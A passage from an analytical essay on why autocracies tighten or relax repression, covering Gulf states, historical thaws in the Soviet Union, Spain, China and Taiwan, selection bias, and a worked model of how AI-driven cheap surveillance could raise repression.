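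Qatar has changed these rules the most. Between 2018 and 2020 it stopped requiring most workers to get their employer's permission to leave the country or change jobs, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month. Saudi Arabia loosened its rules on job changes and travel in 2021 but excluded domestic workers, who are the most isolated. In practice employers kept much of their control, since they could still cancel a worker's residence permit or report the worker for absconding. In Qatar, some new employers still asked workers for a letter of consent that the law no longer required.

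Kuwait has recently tightened control. Freedom House reports that since July 2025 migrants have needed their employer's permission, through a government website or app, to travel abroad. The authorities also arrested and deported hundreds of people that year under a new law that allows deportation for reasons as vague as "morals".

The state can be much harsher when migrants protest. In July 2024 Bangladeshis in the Emirates demonstrated against the government of Bangladesh. Within days a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced three of them to life in prison and 54 others to ten or eleven years. The worst reports come from the Saudi border with Yemen. Human rights researchers concluded in 2023 that guards there had killed hundreds of Ethiopians trying to cross, which the Saudi government denied.

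Much of the coercion of migrants in the Gulf monarchies is meant to keep labour cheap and obedient for citizens and companies. Migrants can't overthrow the rulers, so on the instrumental view the rulers should have little reason to coerce them. A defender of that view could answer that cheap labour helps keep citizens loyal and that rulers worry about being outnumbered. Both points are probably true, but they show that rulers can find it useful to control a group even when it can't overthrow them.

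Workers' treatment improved when someone with influence took their side. Qatar changed its rules after unions filed a complaint with the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, and while the 2022 football World Cup was drawing journalists to its building sites. The 57 Bangladeshis went home in September 2024, after a new government in Dhaka asked the Emirati president to pardon them. MERIP's *Crackdowns and Coalitions in Kuwait* (2018) describes foreign workers with ties to unions abroad campaigning alongside Kuwaiti unions.

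Deportation also makes the Gulf monarchies look less repressive than they are. Their governments can deport troublesome residents instead of imprisoning them, and people who are deported don't appear in counts of prisoners.

### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain's crackdown fits the instrumental view better than the other recent ones. In February 2011, well over 100,000 people marched in a country with fewer than 570,000 citizens. Most wanted constitutional reform, and some Sunnis joined the Shia majority. King Hamad tolerated the protests at first. The opposition asked him to appoint a new cabinet, but his prime minister and his military chief, both powerful relatives, rejected concessions. More protesters then began to demand an end to the monarchy.

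In March about 1,500 soldiers and police crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia, and the government began a full-scale crackdown. An inquiry that the king later appointed counted 35 deaths by mid-April, including five members of the security forces. It found that police had arrested almost 3,000 people and systematically tortured detainees, five of whom died from the torture.

Bahrain's death toll was small in absolute terms because the country is small, but relative to its number of citizens it was nearly six times that of Egypt's revolution in the same months. About 850 people died in Egypt, out of a population of more than 80 million.

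The threat clearly came first, but foreign support probably made the response harsher, because it let hardliners in the ruling family refuse a compromise that a more isolated king might have had to accept. Repression didn't ease after the protests ended. The government dissolved the main opposition party in 2016 and in 2017 carried out its first executions in more than six years. It didn't issue its large pardon until 2024, thirteen years after the uprising.

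### Mass trials in the Emirates

The Emirates had almost no protests in 2011. That March, 133 citizens signed a polite petition for an elected legislature with real powers. Within weeks the authorities arrested several activists, and they later arrested many members of al-Islah, an Islamist association with ties to the Muslim Brotherhood. In July 2013 a court convicted 69 of 94 defendants of plotting against the state and sentenced them to up to fifteen years in prison.

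The Muslim Brotherhood's election wins in Egypt gave the ruling families some reason for alarm, since they could imagine the same happening at home. So fear is a reasonable explanation for the first trial, even if the defendants had little following.

A threat to the rulers is a poor explanation for the second mass trial in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2023 prosecutors brought 84 people to court, most of them already in prison from the earlier case. Many had served their full sentences and should have been released. In July 2024 the court gave 43 of them life terms, largely for setting up an organisation more than a decade before. By then the Muslim Brotherhood had lost power in Egypt and was weak across the region, Mohammed bin Zayed, the president, had no visible rival, and no new threat had appeared. He may have wanted to deter others, or he may simply detest political Islam.

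### Saudi Arabia under Mohammed bin Salman

For decades, senior Saudi princes shared power by running separate armed forces. Mohammed bin Salman ended this after his father became king in 2015. He replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince in June 2017. That November he locked up hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh, and removed another cousin as head of the National Guard. In 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul.

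Some of the repression in Saudi Arabia was a response to danger. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, was bombing Saudi mosques in 2015, and Mohammed bin Salman, a young prince promoted ahead of older relatives, had good reason to fear them. If he was repressing mainly to secure his position, we would expect him to have eased off once he had defeated them.

Executions in Saudi Arabia rose instead. The country executed about 90 people in 2014 and 27 in 2020, during a pause in executions for drug offences that ended in late 2022. *Executions in Saudi Arabia* (2026), by ADHRB, a group that campaigns on human rights in the Gulf, puts the 2024 total at between 338 and 345. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports at least 356 in 2025, the most since monitoring began. Saudi Arabia had executed at least 188 more people by mid-October 2026, a slower pace than in 2025 but still more than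 in most full years on record.

Iran carried out 2,159 of the 2,707 executions that Amnesty International confirmed worldwide in 2025, according to Arab News' *‘Staggering’ Iran toll drives up global executions* (2026). Saudi Arabia accounted for about two-thirds of the rest, excluding China, which keeps its numbers secret.

Most of those executed had not opposed the crown prince. ADHRB finds that about 67 percent of the executions in 2025 were for drug offences in which nobody had died, and that foreigners made up 54 percent of those executed in the first half of 2026. Many were tried without a lawyer or an interpreter. Even if these executions are seen as harsh criminal penalties rather than repression, the courts also execute people for protest and dissent under a loosely worded terrorism law. Since 2015 the state has executed at least 18 people for offences they allegedly committed as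 children.

The crown prince had more people killed when he faced fewer constraints. The record years for killings came when he had no serious rival and jihadist attacks had become rare, so threat is a weak explanation for the increase.

In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman used his power to loosen social controls. In 2016 the government took away the religious police's power to arrest people. Cinemas reopened in 2018, and women gained the right to drive that June. These changes gave millions of Saudis more freedom in their daily lives. Earlier kings had needed the conservative clergy as allies and had let them police behaviour, but the crown prince was strong enough to do without them. He may have wanted the support of young Saudis, or he may never have shared the clergy's aims.

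Mohammed bin Salman relaxed social restrictions but continued to repress political dissent. Weeks before the ban on women driving ended, police arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it, and some later said that interrogators had tortured them. In 2022 an appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years for her posts on Twitter, though later rulings cut the term and she left prison in 2025. As his power grew, Saudi repression depended more on his personal wishes.

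### Kuwait without a parliament

In Kuwait, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to the throne in December 2023, aged 83, and dissolved parliament two months later. Emirs had done this twelve times since 2006, usually because parliament and the cabinet were deadlocked, but this time the reason was a member's speech criticising the emir (Yom 2024, *Will Kuwait's Next Parliament Be Its Last?*). Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in April. On 10 May, four days before it could meet, the emir closed it, suspended parts of the constitution and began to rule by decree (Henderson and Schenker 2024, *A Kuwaiti Reset?*).

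The suspension of Kuwait's parliament was the first unconstitutional one since the country's liberation from Iraq. Kuwait's Freedom House score fell from 38 to 31 within a year, and *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) moved the country from "Partly Free" to "Not Free". In April 2025 an appeal court ruled in the cases of five former members of parliament and two former candidates convicted over their opposition to the closure. Five of the seven received prison sentences of two to four years.

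No uprising or foreign threat preceded the suspension. Iraq had not been a serious danger since American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. There was frustration with parliament, even among critics of the ruling family, because its disputes with ministers had blocked legislation while neighbouring economies pulled ahead. Soufan Center (2024) also points out that the emir could choose his own crown prince more easily without parliament. Al Jasser and Brown (2025), in *Will Kuwait’s Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?*, describe him as having sidelined the ruling family too, so he had fewer people to consult or fear.

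This is roughly what Herb's argument predicts, though it took twenty years. He had suggested that parliament survived after 2003 partly because Kuwaitis were so attached to it that closing it would be politically damaging. The reaction in 2024 was muted, so either the attachment had faded or it had never protected parliament as much as he thought. Qatar also reduced elected representation that November, when a referendum abolished the legislative elections it had first held only three years earlier.

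The emir's government has also been taking away people's citizenship. Freedom House reports that by late 2025 more than 50,000 people had lost it, about one Kuwaiti in thirty. The government says they or their families obtained it by fraud or other illegal means. Kuwait doesn't allow dual nationality, so many had given up another passport and are now stateless. The withdrawals continued through 2026. More than 2,000 people lost their citizenship in June, and The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that those affected in October included a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports 33 more on 6 December.

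Some of Kuwait's citizenship revocations are plainly political. A law from late 2024 lets the government revoke citizenship on security grounds, and those who have lost it include Tareq al-Suwaidan, a well-known preacher with past links to the Muslim Brotherhood. But a large share are women who became Kuwaiti by marrying citizens and posed no threat to the monarchy. The government seems to want a smaller, more exclusive citizenry, which would also leave fewer people with a claim on the oil money. People who lose citizenship will be unable to vote if parliament returns and may lose a state job or pension, which leaves them with about as little leverage as migrant workers.

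## What the relaxations had in common and where they differed

The table compares nine episodes. Eight are relaxations of repression in the Soviet Union, Hungary, East Germany, Spain, China and Taiwan. The ninth is Kuwait's creation of a strong elected parliament, which is the nearest equivalent in the Gulf monarchies because they had no terror to wind down. "Partly" means that the evidence is weak or mixed, and "no sign" that there is little evidence the factor played a part. The cost of repression includes money, prison space and lost output.

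| Episode | Threat fell first | New ruler | Repression cost too much | Ruler needed labour or goodwill | Elites feared each other | Cheaper substitute for violence | Repression rose when threat returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1953–64 | No | Yes | Yes | No sign | Yes | Later | Yes |
| Hungary, 1959–63 | Yes | No | No sign | Yes | No sign | No sign | Never tested |
| East Germany, 1963–65 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No sign | Later | Rose without a new threat |
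| Spain, 1940–45 | Yes | No | Yes | No sign | No sign | Partly | Yes |
| Spain, 1962–66 | Partly | No | No sign | Yes | No sign | Partly | Yes |
| China, 1977–84 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign | Yes |
| Taiwan, mid-1950s | Yes | No | Partly | No sign | No sign | Yes | Partly |
| Taiwan, 1986–87 | No | No | No sign | Yes | No sign | No sign | No |
| Kuwait, 1961–62 | No | No | No sign | Yes | No sign | Yes | The opposite |

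In four of the nine episodes, the threat to the rulers fell before they relaxed repression. This was arguably also true of Spain in the 1960s, where the regime had been secure for years but strikes were increasing. In the other four, rulers relaxed repression while the threat was steady or rising.

The instrumental view is better at explaining why repression rose again when the Soviet, Spanish and Chinese leaders faced a serious new threat. These reversals are good evidence that danger makes rulers repress more. They are weaker evidence that safety makes rulers repress less, because Soviet and Chinese repression had first fallen without any drop in danger.

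In every episode the ruler had some reason to relax besides safety. East Germany came closest to relaxing from safety alone, and its thaw ended after 27 months, though there had been no new uprising. But this pattern is only suggestive, because anyone who checks for four or five other possible reasons will usually find at least one.

The type of repression that fell seems to have depended on what the ruler needed. In Spain in the 1940s and Taiwan in the 1950s, the rulers had become safer but needed little from the people they repressed. Killing and mass imprisonment fell, while political control stayed about as tight. In the five episodes where the rulers clearly needed workers, votes, trade or foreign support, people also gained some freedom. The Soviet thaw is a partial exception, since Khrushchev allowed bolder books with no obvious need to. The pattern is tentative because there are so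 few cases. It suggests that a ruler's safety may be enough to reduce killing but not to make people freer.

### The lag after victory

Regimes took very different amounts of time to relax repression after defeating their enemies. If safety led directly to relaxation, the delays should all have been short. Franco began large-scale parole two years after winning the civil war, and East Germany's thaw came two years after the Berlin Wall went up. In Taiwan, the violence fell about five years after the American navy arrived. Hungary's general amnesty came more than six years after the Soviet invasion, and China's Communists had been in power for almost thirty years before they relaxed repression.

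Even when a regime relaxes repression soon after securing its rule, most of the killing can happen before it does. Franco's regime carried out most of its post-war executions in the first two years. In Hungary, more than half of the executions came after October 1957, when the organised resistance was long over.

One explanation is that a new ruler needs to show he is willing to use force. Licht and Allen (2018) argue in *Repressing for reputation* that opponents test a leader who has broken with the previous regime, so he represses early to deter them. In their data for 1990 to 2005, such breaks produced a short-term rise in repression, and the longer these leaders stayed, the less likely they were to change the level of coercion. Leaders with close ties to the previous government showed neither pattern.

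This theory fits Franco and Kádár, who both took power by force. It may also help explain why Khrushchev and Deng, who inherited states that people already feared, could begin by releasing prisoners. But Kádár's government kept executing people for nearly five years, which a ruler who only wanted a reputation for toughness would not have needed to do. The theory also doesn't explain why repression later fell far below where it started.

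The delay could also come from the momentum that Davenport and Appel attribute to severe repression, or the ruler may take years to believe he is safe. All three explanations are compatible with the view that rulers repress mainly to keep power, but each implies that severe repression can continue for years after a ruler's victory.

### Did the founder have to die?

In seven of the nine episodes, the ruler who relaxed repression had already been in power during the harsher repression, so founders and long-serving dictators can change course themselves. The exceptions are the Soviet Union and China, but those two relaxations affected far more people than the other seven combined.

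Stalin and Mao seem to have been the obstacle to relaxation in their countries. Officials had proposed or tried similar changes under both men without success, and nobody could overrule either of them.

A dictator's death in office usually changes little. *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, reviews the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and finds that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father in 2000 and began to release political prisoners and loosen control of the press, but powerful men from his father's time blocked many of his reforms.

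Repression tends to ease after a long-serving ruler leaves office, even if the regime survives. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) find this pattern in the five years after leaders left office, using data on autocracies since the Cold War. Repression eased most when the outgoing leader had ruled for at least twenty years and had concentrated power in his own hands. They note that repression had often risen late in such a leader's rule, so part of the improvement may be a return to earlier levels.

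### Secure regimes with insecure rulers

In the Soviet Union in 1953, China in 1977 and Saudi Arabia in 2015, the population had little chance of overthrowing the regime, but the people at the top had reason to fear one another. Stalin's heirs weakened the secret police, but Hua Guofeng went on punishing critics and Mohammed bin Salman locked up his relatives.

The difference probably lies in who controlled the police. After Beria's arrest, no Soviet leader could freely use the police against the others, so all the leaders gained from restraining the police. Hua and Mohammed bin Salman each controlled enough of the state to use it against rivals. Insecurity within the elite therefore seems to protect people only when power is fairly evenly divided.

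A purge can also be a sign that a dictator feels secure rather than afraid. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators purge rivals when the danger of a coup is temporarily low. In Sudduth's formal model, officers compare their chance of a successful coup today with their chance later. Suppose their chance is 10 percent now and would recover to 30 percent next year. The dictator can dismiss enough officers to keep next year's chance at 10 percent, and the officers still gain nothing by striking today. But if their chance is already 30 percent and would stay there, any dismissal gives them a reason to strike before they grow weaker, so he leaves them alone.

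Sudduth studied 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 and found that dictators were more likely to purge military officers when the risk of a coup was below its usual level for their country. The Saudi authorities followed a similar logic when they arrested Mohammed bin Nayef in March 2020, almost three years after he was removed as crown prince. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes how they did this without provoking the rest of the royal family to retaliate.

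A ruler who has just become safer from his rivals may repress them more. In Sudduth's model, he purges them because he expects them to recover, and a ruler whose rivals could never recover would gain nothing from a purge. But the model assumes that he cares only about keeping power and its rewards, so it can't show what a ruler with other aims would do.

A ruler can also treat ordinary people and elites differently. *Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) finds that oil wealth increases repression of citizens but reduces purges. In the paper's model, oil gives citizens more to gain from a revolution, so the ruler keeps more well-paid supporters to help him control the population. This fits the Gulf's older arrangement, in which princes shared the ministries, better than it fits Saudi Arabia since 2015. The model also leaves out payments to citizens,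 which are the main way Gulf rulers have avoided unrest.

### When control changed form

In six of the nine episodes, the regime introduced or expanded some other form of control during or after the relaxation. The Soviet police gave warnings, the Stasi ruined careers, and Franco's officials supervised parolees and later punished newspapers after publication. Taiwan's police recruited informers. China loosened its control over farmers' work while expanding forced birth control. There is less evidence of such a replacement in Hungary, Kuwait and 1980s Taiwan, although Hungarians still remembered the executions.

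These substitutes did not necessarily cancel out the relaxation. Even if each KGB warning frightened a dozen other people, most Soviet citizens were far better off than under Stalin. The substitution went further in Taiwan in the 1950s, where the police killed fewer people but could watch a much larger part of the population.

A substitute for violence can explain a fall in violence only if the police had it by the time violence fell. Chiang's reorganised police did, and Spanish parole supervision came alongside the releases. But the KGB adopted warnings as a general policy after most of the camp releases, and the Stasi issued its directive on *Zersetzung* more than ten years after East Germany's thaw. In those two countries, the substitute helps explain how the regime kept control afterwards but does little to explain why it first relaxed.

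### Which conditions mattered

Comparing pairs of cases helps to separate the conditions, although no two cases differ in only one respect.

- **Little immediate danger from the population** looks necessary. None of the nine regimes was about to fall to a popular uprising when it relaxed repression. But it is clearly not sufficient, since the same was true of Stalin's last years and most of Mao's rule. A foreign guarantee isn't sufficient either. Hungary and East Germany had the same protector and ended up with very different levels of repression, while Bahrain's rulers used foreign backing to avoid a compromise of the kind that Kuwait's rulers had to make.

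- **The cost of repression** helps if the ruler is willing to respond to it. Franco emptied his prisons when they became unmanageable, whereas Stalin's police ministry rejected a plan to shrink the camps. Cost is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, but it can decide the timing.

- **A need for labour or goodwill** mattered most for political freedom. Spain in the 1950s and Spain in the 1960s make the closest pair, because the dictator was the same and secure in both decades, but softened only in the second, when he needed Europe. The country was also richer by then and the civil war more distant, so need can't take all the credit.

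- **A new ruler and elites who feared each other** cannot be told apart within the nine episodes, because both were present in the Soviet Union and China and neither was clearly present anywhere else. Syria offers a rough comparison. It had a new ruler who wanted some reforms, but the old elite wanted to keep the system, whereas many of Stalin's and Mao's colleagues had suffered under theirs. This suggests that a new ruler achieves more when the people around him also want protection.

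- **A cheaper substitute** is helpful but not necessary. It probably mattered most in Taiwan in the 1950s, where better policing and greater safety from invasion arrived together. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

The effects of foreign goodwill and electoral competition are just as hard to separate. Taiwan's ruling party, the KMT, tolerated a new opposition party in 1986, while China's leaders sent the army against protesters in 1989. Both had the means to crush their opponents, but only the KMT depended on American weapons and already competed for votes. The comparison suggests that relying on outside support and votes restrained the KMT, but it doesn't show whether the United States or the voters mattered more.

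A ruler may also relax repression because too much of it is dangerous. *Tenure through Tyranny* finds that leaders become more vulnerable to revolution when their repression greatly exceeds what a challenge would normally warrant. A frightened ruler could therefore have good reason to hold back, which also makes relaxation a poor sign that he feels safe.

### The selection problem

Because people chose these cases for their relaxations, comparing them can't show whether security makes relaxation more likely.

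Suppose that 100 autocracies become secure and 15 of them relax repression, while another 100 remain insecure and 15 of those also relax. Security has made no difference, yet a historian could write a convincing book arguing that it led the 15 secure regimes to relax. Readers would need to know about the other 185 regimes to see the mistake.

The definition of relaxation creates another bias because it counts only regimes that stayed in power and leaves out rulers who eased repression and then fell, as Gorbachev did. This makes relaxing look safer than it was. It may also make being secure look more necessary for relaxation than it is, because regimes that relax while in serious danger are more likely to collapse and drop out of the list.

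The famous cases also tend to start from an extreme. Historians notice when a state goes from shooting tens of thousands of people to shooting almost nobody, but few would write about an already mild dictatorship that became slightly milder. Extreme repression is likely to fall eventually for many reasons, including that the regime runs out of victims. Historians also know which regimes survived, so they can easily call a regime secure at a time when its leaders were terrified.

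The nine episodes are also not independent, so they provide fewer than nine separate tests. Khrushchev helped choose Hungary's leader and urged him to accept the American terms. Moscow's decisions also shaped East Germany's, and Chinese leaders tried to avoid repeating Khrushchev's attack on Stalin. Two rows in the table are about the same Spanish dictator.

North Korea is the clearest example of a secure regime that did not relax. The Kim family has ruled for three generations, faces no organised opposition and has nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Should Center Rights in North Korea Policy* (2026) reports that a North Korean minister told the United Nations in September that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed. Yet a UN report summarised in Scoop's *DPRK* (2025) found more surveillance and wider use of the death penalty than a decade earlier, and Human Rights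 Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026) refers to reports of more public executions since then. North Korea's rulers may still fear the richer South, as East Germany's feared West Germany. Xi's China and Saudi Arabia also became more repressive when their regimes looked secure.

A fair sample would have to start with all autocracies, whether or not they later relaxed repression. The 280 regimes in Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* are a possible starting list. Before looking at repression, researchers would need to decide when each regime became secure, using a rule such as five years without a coup attempt, major uprising or foreign attack. They would then need to follow every regime until it fell and measure killings, prisoners, censorship and surveillance separately. Surveillance would be the hardest to measure,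 since many secret police files remain closed.

The appendix to *The Institutional Order of Liberalization* covers part of this work for political reform by listing autocracies that liberalised and what happened next. Albania appears four times, and three of those liberalisations were reversed. The list does not rely on famous cases, but it leaves out regimes that never liberalised and does not directly measure how many people a state killed or jailed.

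Cross-national studies give only limited support to the idea that security leads autocrats to relax repression. Ritter finds that secure leaders repress less often but more severely, which is consistent with the mixed results in the nine episodes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression increased towards the end of very long tenures, and increased most under leaders who went on to die in office. In hindsight these were among the safest dictators, since nobody removed them, yet long survival did not lead them to relax repression. Their repression may have been what kept them safe.

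Davenport and Appel find that democratisation is the main thing that ends severe repression. If so, it is unusual for an autocracy to end it without becoming a democracy, as happened in nearly all the relaxations in the table. They also find that foreign pressure and trade do little once severe repression is under way, although trade agreements can help prevent it. This is compatible with the Hungarian and Spanish cases, where the need for Western trade mattered only after most of the killing was over.

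## What happens when AI makes a ruler safer and repression cheaper

Every regime described so far had to pay large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest of the population. The Stasi needed an enormous staff, and even a KGB warning took an officer's time. These employees could also threaten the ruler, since soldiers and policemen can refuse orders or join a coup.

AI could make a ruler safer and repression cheaper. Software that reads messages and recognises faces can do work that once required thousands of officers, and machines that obeyed the ruler would not mutiny or side with protesters. The ruler would then face less danger, which on the instrumental view should lead him to repress less. But repression would also cost him less, which would tend to make him use more of it. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger and on what the ruler wants besides safety.

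### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a ruler chooses an amount of repression, r, that makes the following total as small as possible:

Vθe^(−r) + cr

V is the value he places on staying in power, θ is his chance of losing power if he doesn't repress at all, and c is the cost of one unit of repression. Because of the factor e^(−r), each unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining danger, so the first units help most. The left half of the sum is his expected loss from being overthrown, and the right half is the total cost of repression.

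He should keep adding repression until a little more would cost as much as it saves. At any level r, a small addition saves Vθe^(−r) and costs c per unit, so he should stop at r = ln(Vθ/c). If Vθ is smaller than c, this level is negative, and his best choice is not to repress at all.

The table sets V at 100 throughout.

| Situation | Threat θ | Unit cost c | Repression r | Remaining chance of overthrow | Total spent on repression |
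|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2% | 4.6 |
| AI reduces only the threat | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| AI reduces the threat and the cost | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 0.02% | 0.09 |

If AI only reduces the threat to the ruler, he stops repressing, as the instrumental view predicts. If it also makes repression cheaper, he represses twice as much as he did before AI while spending about a fiftieth as much. Anyone judging by his police budget would wrongly conclude that he had relaxed repression.

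In this example, the level of repression depends only on the ratio of threat to cost. If both fell tenfold, repression would stay at 2.3. AI therefore increases repression if it reduces the cost by a larger factor than it reduces the threat.

At the AI price of 0.02, the ruler would stop repressing only if his chance of being overthrown fell to one in 5,000. If repression became cheaper still, he would need to be even safer before he stopped. The price stops mattering only when θ reaches zero, because repression then adds nothing to his safety. When police were expensive, it made little practical difference whether a ruler was very safe or perfectly safe, but it could matter a great deal when they are nearly free.

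If the ruler also enjoys controlling people, and values this pleasure at b per unit of repression, his net cost per unit is c − b. Before AI, a b of 0.5 would raise repression only from 2.3 to about 2.6. Once AI lowers c far below 0.5, each extra unit of repression leaves him better off, so he represses as much as he can, even if θ is zero.

A dislike of harming people has the opposite effect. If it is worth 0.5 per unit, it reduces repression from 2.3 to 2.1 before AI. Once AI has reduced the threat and made repression cheaper, the same dislike reduces repression from 4.6 to about 1.3. The ruler's character therefore matters much more when repression is cheap, and writers disagree about what powerful people would want in that position.

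The example leaves out the backlash that repression can provoke and the ruler's uncertainty about how much danger he faces. It also treats killing and surveillance as a single quantity. AI will probably cut the cost of surveillance much more than the cost of killing, so total repression in this sense could rise while deaths fell.

### Tinpots and totalitarians

The economist Ronald Wintrobe made the ruler's aims central to his model of dictatorship. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) compares two extreme types. A "tinpot" wants palaces, expensive cars and Swiss bank accounts, and tries to spend as little as possible on staying in office. A "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. Both gain power from a mix of repression and loyalty, and both can buy loyalty with rewards.

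When the economy does well and people become more loyal, the tinpot has more power than he needs to stay in office, so he saves money by repressing less. The totalitarian always wants more power, so he uses the extra support to repress more without weakening his position. In a slump, the tinpot represses more to make up for lost loyalty, and the totalitarian has to repress less.

Wintrobe (1998) gives Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, the Shah of Iran, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Manuel Noriega of Panama as examples of tinpots. Most rulers would fall between the extremes, since a dictator in the full model can care about both power and personal consumption.

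Some of the earlier cases fit this model quite well. Franco's government softened as Spain grew rich, as a tinpot's would. China's Communist Party relaxed repression when its economy and reputation were weak, and tightened it again under Xi Jinping, when the country was far wealthier. But because the model has two types of ruler who respond in opposite ways, it can fit almost any history unless someone classifies the ruler before looking at what he did.

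In a review of *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, Caplan (1999) disputes two of Wintrobe's readings of history. Wintrobe wrote that growth in China had brought "not the slightest relaxation of repression". Caplan objects that Mao's successors had sharply curtailed the horrors of the Cultural Revolution, and that far worse ones had come before it. Wintrobe also thought Soviet history confirmed that totalitarian regimes relax as the economy worsens. Caplan replies that this at best confuses how prosperous a country is with how fast it is growing.

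In the model, a tinpot, who wants to stay in office at the lowest cost, would repress less if his subjects became more loyal. But if AI made repression cheap while loyalty still cost money, he would have reason to cut rewards and use the police instead. He might become both more repressive and less generous even if he had no wish to dominate anyone.

### Rulers who can't afford to lose

The worked example treats the value of power as fixed, but it depends partly on what would happen to the ruler if he lost it. A ruler who expects a comfortable retirement has less to lose than one who expects to be executed.

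Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, model a dictator's fear of being punished for past crimes once he is out of office. The more crimes he has accumulated, the more he gains from repression that keeps him in power, and the new repression adds to the total. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, and the same person could end up in either. A ruler with little to answer for represses lightly, while one with a great deal to answer for represses heavily and continues to do so.

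Their main example of a ruler who got worse is Robert Mugabe, who came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980 promising reconciliation. The victims of the Gukurahundi killings in the 1980s were supporters of his rival Joshua Nkomo. The Zimbabwean politician Roy Bennett believed that Mugabe's biggest motive for holding on to power was fear of revenge for these killings.

Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, by contrast, became less repressive. He took power in December 1981 and began with killings, arrests and torture, but later allowed elections and left office when his constitutional terms ran out. Larcom and colleagues attribute his change to unrest at home and pressure from abroad, so greater safety was not why he relaxed repression. They chose both his case and Mugabe's to illustrate their model, so neither is a real test of it. The Gukurahundi massacres also took place during the years they describe as Mugabe's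 promising ones.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) links the same fear to bad decisions. Repressing the opposition makes a challenge less likely in the short term, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for repression. A rival who overthrows him has good reason to repress him in turn, because he would be dangerous if he returned to power. The ruler therefore has more to lose from being overthrown, and he starts to choose his advisers differently.

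A ruler with a lot to lose prefers a less able adviser, even though he gets worse advice, because a very able one can tell when the ruler is vulnerable and therefore when it is safe to betray him. The less able adviser can't be sure, so he stays loyal for fear of being on the losing side.

The model also has an outcome in which winners leave losers alone and everyone has less to fear. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. Taiwan's KMT, whose leaders could survive defeat, is a more peaceful example.

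AI could free a ruler from some of these pressures. If an AI adviser were both competent and reliably loyal, he would not have to trade one quality for the other, and if nobody could ever remove him, he would have no reason to fear punishment. But making his overthrow unlikely, rather than impossible, might not be enough to reduce repression. In the worked example, suppose past crimes raise V from 100 to 1,000, while AI cuts the chance of overthrow from one in five to one in a thousand and the price of repression to 0.02. The ruler then chooses repression of about 3.9, up from 2.3 before AI.

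### Fear that hides what people think

Rulers also repress because they don't know how safe they are. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader, expected a friendly crowd when he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest, but people jeered at him, and within four days he was dead. Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less honestly they speak, and the less he knows about the danger he is in.

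*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. The ruler sees a public sign of how popular he is, such as a cheering crowd, and decides whether to mobilise his security forces. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. More repressive regimes can mobilise more easily, but their people are more likely to fake support.

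Fear makes a cheering crowd weaker evidence that a ruler is popular. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that he is popular, and a public that likes him always cheers. If an unhappy public would cheer only 10 percent of the time, seeing a crowd cheer raises the chance that he is popular to 81 percent. If fear makes an unhappy public cheer 80 percent of the time, the same cheering raises it only to 35 percent.

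The result depends on how repressive the regime is. In a mild one, cheering is a sign of real support, so the opposition stays quiet and the ruler can leave his forces in their barracks. In a moderately repressive one, he may gamble that the support is real, as Ceauşescu did. In a very repressive one, he mobilises his forces every time, because he can't trust the cheering and has little to lose by mobilising. He may then use force against a threat that doesn't exist.

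AI might help a ruler out of this dilemma by letting him find out what people say in private. If he learned that they were content, he could safely relax repression. In Taiwan, according to Greitens, better information let the police arrest fewer people at random. But AI would also make it cheaper to mobilise, and a ruler who can mobilise for almost nothing will do so at the slightest doubt. Better information would therefore restrain him only if it reduced his doubts enough to outweigh the lower cost of mobilising.

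AI could also make propaganda more persuasive, but this would not necessarily reduce the need for police. Some theorists treat propaganda as a substitute for repression, but in their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin show that each can also make the other more effective.

In their example, people act on favourable reports about the ruler only if the reports are honest often enough. Suppose most citizens see a 40 percent chance that he is strong, while sceptics see a 20 percent chance. If he is in fact weak, his media can falsely call him strong two-thirds of the time before most citizens stop listening, but only a quarter of the time before the sceptics do. When there are too many sceptics to ignore, he has to keep his media honest enough to persuade them. Once he has jailed enough of them, his media can lie much more often and still persuade everyone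 else.

### Rulers who let people protest

Some rulers allow protests they could stop by force. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) tries to explain why Eastern Europe's communist governments did this in 1989, when most of their police still followed orders.

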